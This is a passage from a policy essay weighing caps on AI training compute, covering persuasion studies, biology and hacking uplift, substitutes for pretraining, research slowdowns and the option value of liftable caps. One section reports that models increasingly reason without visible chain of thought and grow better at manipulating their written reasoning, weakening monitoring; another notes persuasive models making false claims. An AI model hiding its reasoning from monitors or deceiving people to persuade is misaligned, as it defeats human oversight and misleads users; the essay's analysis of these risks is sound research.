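*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) extended the work to conversations. Almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Ten times as much pretraining compute made a model about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and presumably built on the same pretrained model, differed by 3.5 points. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, a gain that large would take about 150 times as much pretraining compute.

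The researchers also trained some models specifically to persuade, which made them up to 51 percent more persuasive. Telling models to use particular tactics made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The most effective tactic was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, although the models then made more false claims. After persuasion training, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, was about as persuasive as the earlier version of GPT-4o. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Even under the MIRI draft treaty, which has a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train it with official approval.

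A later preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), found that AI systems beat champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. These results bear on H'(X) because they show how much harm a persuasive model might do, but they don't show that more training compute produced the skill. Controlled comparisons suggest that a cap on large training runs would do little for someone whose main fear is manipulation.

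### Biology

A model could help someone make a biological weapon either by improving their plan or by helping them carry it out. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems, includes evidence about plans. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus with AI and the internet as with the internet alone.

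The best evidence about carrying out such work is less alarming. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks resembled the main stages of building a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent).

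The trial had too few successes to rule out a real effect. If AI had doubled a novice's chance of finishing, a trial of this size would probably have missed it. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence of how much a model from late 2026 would help.

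Developers have since become more worried about their own models. In April 2025, OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini were below its "High" risk level in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Three months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that level in biology, as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

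As their general ability rose, OpenAI's models reached the "High" level in cybersecurity later than in biology. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model, from March 2026, as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. The gap between the two dates is some evidence that a single scale of ability is too simple, but the dates depend partly on how cautious OpenAI chose to be. When OpenAI raised its assessment in biology, the loss of its pretrained models had hardly changed since GPT-4, which suggests that something other than better pretraining led to the higher assessment.

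AISI and Hong's team both compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so their results don't measure the effect of a training cap. To apply the two-ability test, researchers would have to give some novices a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and others a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, with the same post-training, and compare how much each model helped with dangerous work and with ordinary medical research.

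### Reasoning that nobody can read

The most direct argument that pretraining adds more to risk than to value is about oversight. A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers read these steps, usually with another model's help, for signs of intent to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, described this method as promising but imperfect, since it misses some misbehaviour.

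Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning works best when the model has to write that reasoning down to solve a hard problem. If it can solve the problem without writing out the steps, developers see only the answer. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that better pretraining has made OpenAI's models much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning. He gives two other reasons why the company can rely less on this kind of monitoring. The models' reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise, and the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

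If Pachocki is right, planning without showing it in written reasoning is a dangerous ability that grows with pretraining. Customers get little from it, because they care about the answer and not about where the model did its thinking. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model's reasoning was easier to monitor, but inference cost more.

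That trade-off limits the loss from a cap. Suppose a company sells a billion answers a day, and the computing for each costs 1 cent with a large model or 2 cents with a smaller model that thinks for longer. A cap that ruled out the large model would cost the company an extra $3.65 billion a year, however valuable the answers were. The loss would be greater only if customers wanted something that the smaller model couldn't do however long it thought.

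OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports Pachocki's statement but complicates the case for a pretraining cap. Its researchers found that models with a lower pretraining loss reasoned better without a written chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write in it. If a developer responded to a pretraining cap with more reinforcement learning, its models might therefore do less hidden reasoning, but their written reasoning might also be less trustworthy. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model.

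All of this evidence comes from OpenAI. The company has little to gain from announcing that its models are getting harder to supervise, which makes the claim more credible. But a link between loss and weaker oversight supports Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits.

There is less evidence from outside the company. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, gave models maths problems and made them answer without writing out any reasoning. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), he estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the problems that take a person about three and a half minutes, and that this length had been doubling every nine months. That is fast, but slower than the growth in METR's task lengths, which are measured with models free to write as much reasoning as they like. So up to the end of 2025, hidden reasoning seems to have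 improved more slowly than useful ability. The comparison is rough because an AI model estimated how long people would need to solve Greenblatt's problems.

The balance may have changed since then. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. That would fit Pachocki's account, because Astra's pretraining was much better than that of earlier models. But its reinforcement learning also changed, so either change could be responsible.

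### Useful abilities that also outrun the average

A search for dangerous abilities that grow faster than a general index will nearly always find some, because the index is a kind of average, with some abilities growing faster than it and others more slowly. A search for useful abilities that grow faster than the index will also find a few.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* recounts that once OpenAI's models began to make mathematical discoveries, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. Models have improved at programming about as fast as at hacking. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on long analyses of genetic data while using fewer tokens. Such analyses could help people develop medicines.

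A cap on training compute prevents all of these gains together, so an advocate can't compare the fastest-growing danger with average usefulness. Suppose a training run would add $30 billion of expected harm from hacking and $10 billion of value from a slight improvement in general ability. Counting only those effects, the cap would have a net benefit of $20 billion. But if the run would also make models much better at mathematics and programming, and that improvement is worth another $35 billion, the cap would prevent $45 billion of value along with the $30 billion of harm.

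Which abilities improve fastest also depends on what developers choose to train. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it, but says the company prioritizes automated AI research. If a dangerous ability comes mostly from training on particular tasks, a government could restrict only that training. This would work better for a narrow skill such as political persuasion than for hacking, which draws on the same knowledge of code as ordinary programming.

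### When attackers and defenders need the same skill

So far X has done only harm, but hacking ability also helps defenders, because security teams look for the same flaws as criminals and try to find them first. If an improvement in hacking ability lets criminals do $30 billion more damage but helps defenders prevent $25 billion of it, a cap that prevents the improvement avoids only $5 billion in net harm.

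Defenders have already benefited from frontier models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that in less than three weeks the models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other people's AI.

The skills that improve fastest may still favour attackers. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, but that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Finding a flaw is most of what a defender needs to fix it, whereas an attacker also needs a working exploit. Exploits also help defenders, who can use them to confirm that a suspected flaw is real and to decide which flaws to fix first. Only one of the tests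 in Epoch AI's cybersecurity index is explicitly about defence, so it is hard to say how quickly the two sides are improving.

A cap could give defenders useful time even if they and attackers gained equally from each new model, because defenders take longer to use what they learn. Suppose a widely used program has 1,000 flaws, of which today's models can find 600 and the next generation could find 800. If criminals get the next generation when defenders have fixed only 100 flaws, they have 700 to exploit. If a cap delays it until defenders have fixed all 600 that today's models can find, criminals have 200. The delay helps much less if programmers add flaws as fast as they fix them, or if criminals can get the next generation from a developer who ignores the cap.

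## What a training cap leaves free and what it slows indirectly

The simplest model assumed that a cap on training compute changes nothing else. In practice, developers would move chips and money towards whatever the cap leaves free, such as post-training or inference, and win back some of the capability they had lost. They might also have to run fewer or smaller experiments, and so find better methods more slowly. A scaling curve shows neither effect, because it describes what happens when training compute changes and everything else stays the same. The full effect is:

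capability prevented ≈ loss from less training compute − gains from substitutes + loss from slower research

A cap has little downside if substitutes make up for nearly all the missing compute, because it then hardly constrains anyone. But if the cap slows research a lot, it could prevent a great deal of progress, even on a flat stretch of the curve.

### How GPT-5 got by with less training compute

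OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number GPT version. GPT-5 broke this pattern and probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Researchers then learned to train models to reason before answering, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

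Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a company that spends $2 million on post-training can cut its pretraining budget from $200 million to $20 million and get the same result. The estimate relies on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but experiments on large models are slow and expensive, and the company was short of time. Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as "a big disaster".

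To stay on the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, which is the ceiling Aguirre proposed for all training. A slightly lower ceiling would have ruled out a GPT-5 that large but allowed the one OpenAI actually built, so it would have neither deprived the public of anything nor made anyone safer.

OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute in total to develop than GPT-4.5. A cap on R&D compute could therefore have constrained OpenAI in 2025 even if a cap on final training runs did not.

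Loss may have stayed level for years partly because developers had stopped scaling up pretraining, and not because scaling had stopped working. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Growth of fivefold a year, the trend for the largest runs, would have produced a 56-fold increase. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, tripling compute cuts reducible loss by only about 15 percent.

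Hooker warned in 2024 that rules based on training compute miss improvements that need little of it, such as letting a model reason for longer or use tools. By 2025, critics could also argue that nearly every major AI regulation rested on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs drove progress, just as they seemed to be ceasing to do so. This later criticism looks weaker now, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes partly to compute. A continued role for pretraining compute also fits Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Hooker's warning still holds, because a developer with a better pretrained model can also let it reason for longer.

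### What reinforcement learning and inference can replace

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 how much each kind of compute improves a model's capabilities. He started from charts OpenAI had published of its reasoning model o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Giving the model 100 times as much inference compute raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, that compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to raise the score from 20 to 80 percent.

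Ord combined this with earlier estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference has about the same effect as a hundredfold increase in pretraining. The bottom row of the table gives his result for one GPT generation, and the top row applies the same proportions to half a generation.

| Gain in capability | Pretraining | Inference | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a GPT generation | 10 times | About 30 times | 1,000 times |
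| One GPT generation | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Scaling up reinforcement learning at first added little to total training compute, because developers had been using so little of it. If reinforcement learning takes 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 percent. If it already takes as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thinks developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling training compute. Another millionfold increase would take about a million times as much compute as today's training. Epoch AI also expected the rapid growth in post-training to last little more than another year.

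The effect of a pretraining cap therefore depends on when it takes effect. In 2024, developers could have made up for the missing pretraining with reinforcement learning that took little compute, so the cap would have forgone little value and prevented little harm. Once developers have used up the gains available for little compute, the same cap forgoes more value and prevents more harm.

These figures are rough because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes. They also come from mathematics problems with definite answers, which suit reinforcement learning unusually well. Ord also expected slower progress from scaling compute. Epoch AI's general index has kept rising at about its earlier rate, but pretraining improved too, so the index doesn't show whether he was right about reinforcement learning.

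Inference is an imperfect substitute for pretraining because a developer pays for it again with every answer. Suppose a cap cuts pretraining compute to a tenth, and the developer makes up for it with 30 times as much inference. An answer that used to cost 1 cent now costs 30 cents. A company that sells a billion answers a day would pay an extra $106 billion a year, so it would probably serve most customers a weaker model.

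The higher price would matter less to a criminal who needs only one successful attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution to AISI's Zero Energy simulation cost about $50 to run. At 30 times the price it would cost about $1,500, which is still cheap for breaking into a company. A chemist looking for one promising drug would also pay. The cap would therefore mostly prevent cheap, everyday uses rather than the rare, deliberate attacks that some advocates fear. However, this calculation assumes that a weaker model can complete the attack if it reasons for long enough, and on the hardest tasks it might never succeed.

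### Which compute the cap counts

Final training runs take only about a tenth of R&D compute, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on them in 2024. For example, a developer with 100 units of R&D compute might use 8 to pretrain its next model, 2 to post-train it and 90 for experiments.

| What the cap limits | Ceiling | A lawful response |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the final model | 1 unit | Move 7 units to post-training |
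| All training of the final model | 2 units | Move 8 units to experiments, and let the finished model reason for longer |
| All R&D compute | 20 units | Cut experiments, and sell the spare compute as inference |

The developer might even do slightly more research under a cap on the final model's training. The AI Futures Model, a mathematical forecast of AI progress, assumes that ten times as much compute for experiments increases research effort about 2.5-fold. At that rate, increasing experiment compute from 90 units to 98 raises research effort by about 3 percent. If a cap on all R&D compute cuts experiment compute from 90 units to 18, research effort falls by almost half.

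felipecalerof, who proposes capping R&D compute, would therefore keep a cap on individual training runs only as a backstop against evasion.

Counting R&D compute is harder, because inspectors have to decide what the chips are doing. One option from the AI Futures Project is to require each company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies might relabel ordinary research as safety research, so they would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost of research that also helped its rivals.

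Companies can also pass off some research as ordinary inference. A company could sell answers to a partner, which would filter them and sell them back as training data. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. Epoch AI raises the related problem of whether the compute used to train a large model should count toward the total of a small model trained on its output. If it doesn't, a developer could keep using a large model from before the cap to generate training data, and the models trained on that data would count as small.

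### How smaller developers catch up

A developer that stays below a training cap still benefits from cheaper chips and better algorithms. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use this to argue that the frontier's advantage will eventually shrink. They compare a small developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57-fold each year.

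They assume that $1,000 initially buys 10^20 FLOP. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Loss follows a scaling law much like Hoffmann and colleagues':

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The leader's effective compute grows about 14-fold a year and the small developer's about fourfold. At first the gap between their losses widens. Later both losses approach the floor of 1.7, so the leader's extra spending can reduce its loss only slightly. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following results.

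| Years | Leader's budget | Small developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The leader's advantage over the small developer peaks after a little over three years. By the tenth year, the leader spends 336,000 times as much as the small developer, but its advantage is less than half what it was at the peak. If the small model can do nearly everything the large one can, a cap that stops only the leader sacrifices little value and prevents little harm.

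That conclusion depends on the measure, because the leader's advantage could shrink in loss while growing in task length. In the tenth year, the small developer's loss is 0.10 above the floor and the leader's is 0.014 above it. If mistakes fell in proportion to this remaining loss, the leader's model could complete tasks seven times as long as the small developer's could, up from less than twice as long in the third year. Gundlach and colleagues likewise find that the leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let a model learn more than how to imitate human text.

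Their evidence from released models is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best scores approached those of the best models at any price. When they grouped models by size instead, the gap with the best models seemed to stay constant or grow. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that frontier abilities reached open models on personal computers in less than a year, which suggests that access to these abilities spreads quickly.

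Smaller developers can also train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The Institute for Progress has tried to measure the effect, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months.

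That estimate is based on little evidence. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a stronger model's answers help when a developer first teaches its own model to reason, but says they aren't the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds distillation's effect mixed and hard to measure, partly because outsiders can't tell how much data the developers collected or what they used it for.

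A cap on the leading developers would also slow many who never reach it, because followers can't distill a model that nobody has trained. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months but estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because they would have to make more of the discoveries themselves.

### Experiments that a cap would have prevented

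How much research a cap prevents depends first on how much compute useful experiments need. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP in its experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

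Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP. These were mostly faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a model to check the result. Some did require a lot of hardware for a short time.

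Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under different compute caps. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute (about 10^21 FLOP) would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His method could mislead in either direction. He counts only published experiments, which leaves out failures and later tests on larger models. He also leaves out post-training and the secret methods of closed developers. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would waste less of it, by stopping bad experiments early or looking for ideas that need little compute to test.

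Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, total FLOP grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one will need 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which is the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty. The treaty would still allow many of these projects if they obtained approval, because it limits individual training runs, whereas Barnett adds up all the experiments in a paper. A cap of 10^24 FLOP on total R&D compute could stop them.

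### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. It also doesn't show whether an innovation helps as much under a cap as at the frontier. *Meek Models* assumes it does, because in its calculation better algorithms multiply everyone's compute by the same amount.

Later in 2025, a different team led by Gundlach tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025). They removed modern improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same loss. All the improvements together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. With generous estimates for methods the team hadn't tested, the reduction was still less than a factor of 100. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated a 22,000-fold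 gain between 2012 and 2023.

Scale could explain much of the difference. The team compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer was about eight times as efficient at a level of loss that small models reach easily, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss. The team extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets and estimated that the switch to early Transformers raised efficiency by a factor of 352. Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between model size and training text raised it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 percent of the progress the team could reconstruct.

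If this is right, a cap deprives developers of compute and of much of the benefit of better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme example to show how this could happen:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose a cap holds T at 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing, because the model is too small to use the better algorithms.

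A cap could also prevent researchers from recognising a good idea. Barnett's figures imply that a team could have invented the Transformer under a very strict cap, but might have seen only an eightfold gain and never learned that it would grow to hundreds-fold at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might even do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale.

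The evidence for this is thin. The largest Transformer in their scaling experiments had 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, and it is sensitive to small errors in the LSTM's curve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* searched data from many published models for improvements that grow with scale and found the effect negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out another possible explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their employers were scaling up. If so, under a cap they would look for algorithms that work best with little compute, and past experience would overstate how much the cap slows them.

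### How long a cap would delay AI

Forecasts of the delay range from about a year to most of a decade, largely because they describe different restrictions.

| Estimate | Restriction | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Compute growth stops at the start of 2027 | Automated coder in 2039 instead of 2030 |
| AI Futures Model | Compute growth stops at the start of 2029 | Automated coder in March 2031, about a year late |
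| Institute for Progress, reported by ChinaTalk | One group of developers has a sixteenth of another's compute | 13 months, or about half that with distillation |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's compute grows more slowly from about 2028 | Four years for month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability, seven at 80 percent |

An automated coder is an AI system so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The two runs of the AI Futures Model use one team member's assumptions about AI progress. Their results differ so much because a freeze on growth lets developers keep the compute they already have. If the freeze began in 2029 instead of 2027, developers would have two more years' worth of chips and discoveries, and much less work left, only about a year.

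The Institute for Progress compares developers at one moment. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling puts a developer about three months ahead. By the same rule, a single tenfold cut would set a developer back 11 months. If a developer's compute were frozen while others tripled theirs annually, it would fall another five months behind every year.

This probably understates the effect of a cap that covers everyone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that compute-poor laboratories are unlikely to innovate faster than compute-rich ones. They can still replicate what the others find, so a Chinese company with little compute can use methods that American companies discovered with a lot of it. If every developer faces the same cap, there is no compute-rich developer to copy from.

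Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model that wider effect. Task length depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. Both METR's task lengths and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at steady exponential rates until 2025. The researchers derive that:

growth rate of task length = constant × growth rate of compute

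If compute grows half as fast, the length of task that an AI can complete also grows half as fast. Under this model of AI progress, a permanent freeze on compute would eventually bring growth in task length close to zero, although better algorithms would still increase it somewhat for a while.

The paper tests part of the model by comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because methods were nearly the same across sizes within each family. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The paper describes this evidence as consistent with the theory but not decisive.

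They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, models reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay grows to seven years at 80 percent reliability, because that level takes longer to reach and more of the wait falls in the years of slow growth. This scenario involves no cap, so if growth would have slowed anyway, a cap's effect is only the delay it adds.

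The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research so much that compute no longer limits it. The AI Futures Model includes research done by AI, but it also assumes that a shortage of compute for experiments eventually limits what extra coding labour can achieve. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted that limits on compute would slow progress only "somewhat", because developers would put more effort into algorithms. The delay from a cap therefore depends heavily on how well researchers, human or AI, can make up for the experiments it prevents.

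### Effects on value and harm

In the example of Anna and Boris, holding developers to 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 meant forgoing $44 billion a year. The table uses invented proportions to show how that figure changes if substitutes recover three-quarters of the lost capability, or if slower research doubles the loss.

| Effects included | Forgone value | Harm avoided (Anna) | Harm avoided (Boris) |
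|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | $44 billion | $18 billion | $110 billion |
| Training compute and substitutes | $11 billion | $4 billion | $28 billion |
| Training compute and slower research | $88 billion | $35 billion | $220 billion |
| All of them | $55 billion | $22 billion | $138 billion |

When developers can substitute for the capped compute, the cap costs less and provides less safety. Slower research increases both the cost and the safety benefit. Anna still opposes the cap and Boris still supports it. An advocate who argues that the cap costs little because developers have substitutes can't also claim the safety benefit that slower research would bring if they had none.

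A cap can still change the benefits and the risks by different amounts. Extra inference compute may make up for less training in a few attacks that each use a lot of it, but not in billions of answers that each use little, which would weaken the case for a cap. A limit on R&D compute could also slow safety research, unless it exempted that work, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

Slower research also affects who can build a dangerous model. Barnett uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^24 in a little over four years, and developers could then create it without breaking the MIRI ceiling. If research slowed to half its present speed, the same drop would take more than eight years. Everyone would also wait longer for the benefits of cheap models, but for someone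 who mainly fears small and careless developers, the extra years may matter more than any effect the cap has on the largest companies.

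## Caps that can be tightened or lifted later

Governments could adopt a cap, watch how AI develops, and then tighten, raise or abolish it. The simplest model omits this option because it only compares having no cap with having a cap that never changes. Someone who accepts that returns are flat today can therefore still want a cap in case they steepen. A cap that forbids only nearly harmless runs this year may forbid more harmful ones in three years. A government that already had a working cap wouldn't have to negotiate one in an emergency.

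This argument relies on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. It could avoid the symmetry objection, because officials who lift a cap at the right moment keep its protection while they need it and then restore the benefits it held back.

### Why keeping a choice open has value

Economists developed the idea for decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered wilderness that people can't restore once they destroy it. Suppose a government can sell the timber in an old forest for $10 million, either this year or next. Before next year, it will learn from a survey whether the standing forest is worth $18 million or nothing, and the two are equally likely. If the government waits, it can keep the forest if it proves valuable and fell it otherwise. Waiting is therefore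 worth $14 million on average, $4 million more than felling the forest now, even though the standing forest is worth only $9 million on average.

Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average choose the irreversible action too often. Neither result implies that waiting is always right. If the survey never arrives, or if its findings couldn't change the decision, the government gains nothing by waiting for it.

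Training a dangerous model may be the step in AI most like felling the forest. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, so anyone who has them can easily copy them. A government that deleted a dangerous model couldn't prove to its rivals that no copy survived. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training, but a few chips can run it, so inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as giant data centres.

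A cap also does irreversible harm, because patients die waiting for cures that an unnecessary pause delays. But lifting the cap stops that loss from growing, while banning a dangerous model doesn't recover the copies already made. Option value is therefore mainly a reason to use caps against permanent dangers. It is a much weaker reason for a cap aimed at political persuasion, which a later law might still curb.

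Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes industries more productive but may cause a disaster, and some industries that adopt it can't return to their old methods. Society becomes more confident that no disaster is coming as time passes without one, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

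In that last result, delay can be worthwhile even though harm grows in step with benefit, as the symmetry objection assumes. The result doesn't help advocates who believe in flat returns, though, because by the same reasoning slow progress weakens the case for delay. The model also deals with delaying the use of a technology rather than its development, and society learns about the danger simply by waiting. If people can find out what larger AI models do only by training them, a cap on training prevents the learning that was supposed to justify it. felipecalerof opposes an early pause partly for this reason.

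### A cap with three possible futures

An invented example shows how much the power to lift a cap could be worth. In it, returns have a 70 percent chance of staying flat, in which case the cap prevents almost no harm or benefit and its net value is zero. The cap leaves society $60 billion better off if returns steepen and bring mostly dangerous abilities, which has a 15 percent chance. It leaves society $30 billion worse off if returns steepen and bring mostly useful abilities, which also has a 15 percent chance.

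A permanent cap is worth, in billions of dollars:

0.15 × 60 − 0.15 × 30 = 4.5

If officials lift the cap as soon as they recognise the harmless case, they avoid the $30 billion loss:

0.15 × 60 = 9

A government could also prepare without imposing a cap. It could write the law, train inspectors and wait for signs of danger. Suppose that it would then act late and secure only half the benefit:

0.15 × 60 × ½ = 4.5

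The cap that officials can lift beats each alternative by $4.5 billion. It beats the permanent cap because the public gets the useful abilities, and preparation because it is already in force when the dangerous abilities become possible.

The 70 percent chance of flat returns contributes nothing to any of these figures. An advocate who relies on option value is therefore no longer claiming that flat returns make the cap worthwhile. Flat returns only mean that little is lost by keeping the cap until something changes.

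The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. Upkeep is the total cost, over a cap's life, of the yearly inspections and paperwork it requires whatever happens to returns. For simplicity, we assume preparation costs nothing.

| Assumption changed | Permanent cap | Cap that officials can lift | Preparation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Flat returns 90% likely, each steep case 5% | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
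| Dangerous case 5% likely, harmless case 25% | −4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Officials lift the cap late, losing half the useful abilities | 4.5 | 6.75 | 4.5 |
| Late action secures 90% of the benefit | 4.5 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Upkeep costs 2 | 2.5 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Upkeep costs 2, and flat returns 90% likely | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The option to lift a cap matters most to someone who thinks the next leap will probably be harmless. Given the odds in the third row, that person should reject a permanent cap but could accept a temporary one.

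The last row is a problem for the flat-returns argument because upkeep costs the same however unlikely the steep cases are. If upkeep costs $2 billion and the two steep cases are equally likely, someone who is more than about 87 percent sure of flat returns should prefer preparation. Above about 93 percent, they should prefer no cap even if preparation isn't available.

These calculations also assume that officials always know which case they are in. If they mistook each case for the other a fifth of the time, the cap in the first row would be worth 6.3 instead of 9. If they were wrong more than a third of the time, they would do better never to lift the cap.

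### Whether a warning would arrive in time

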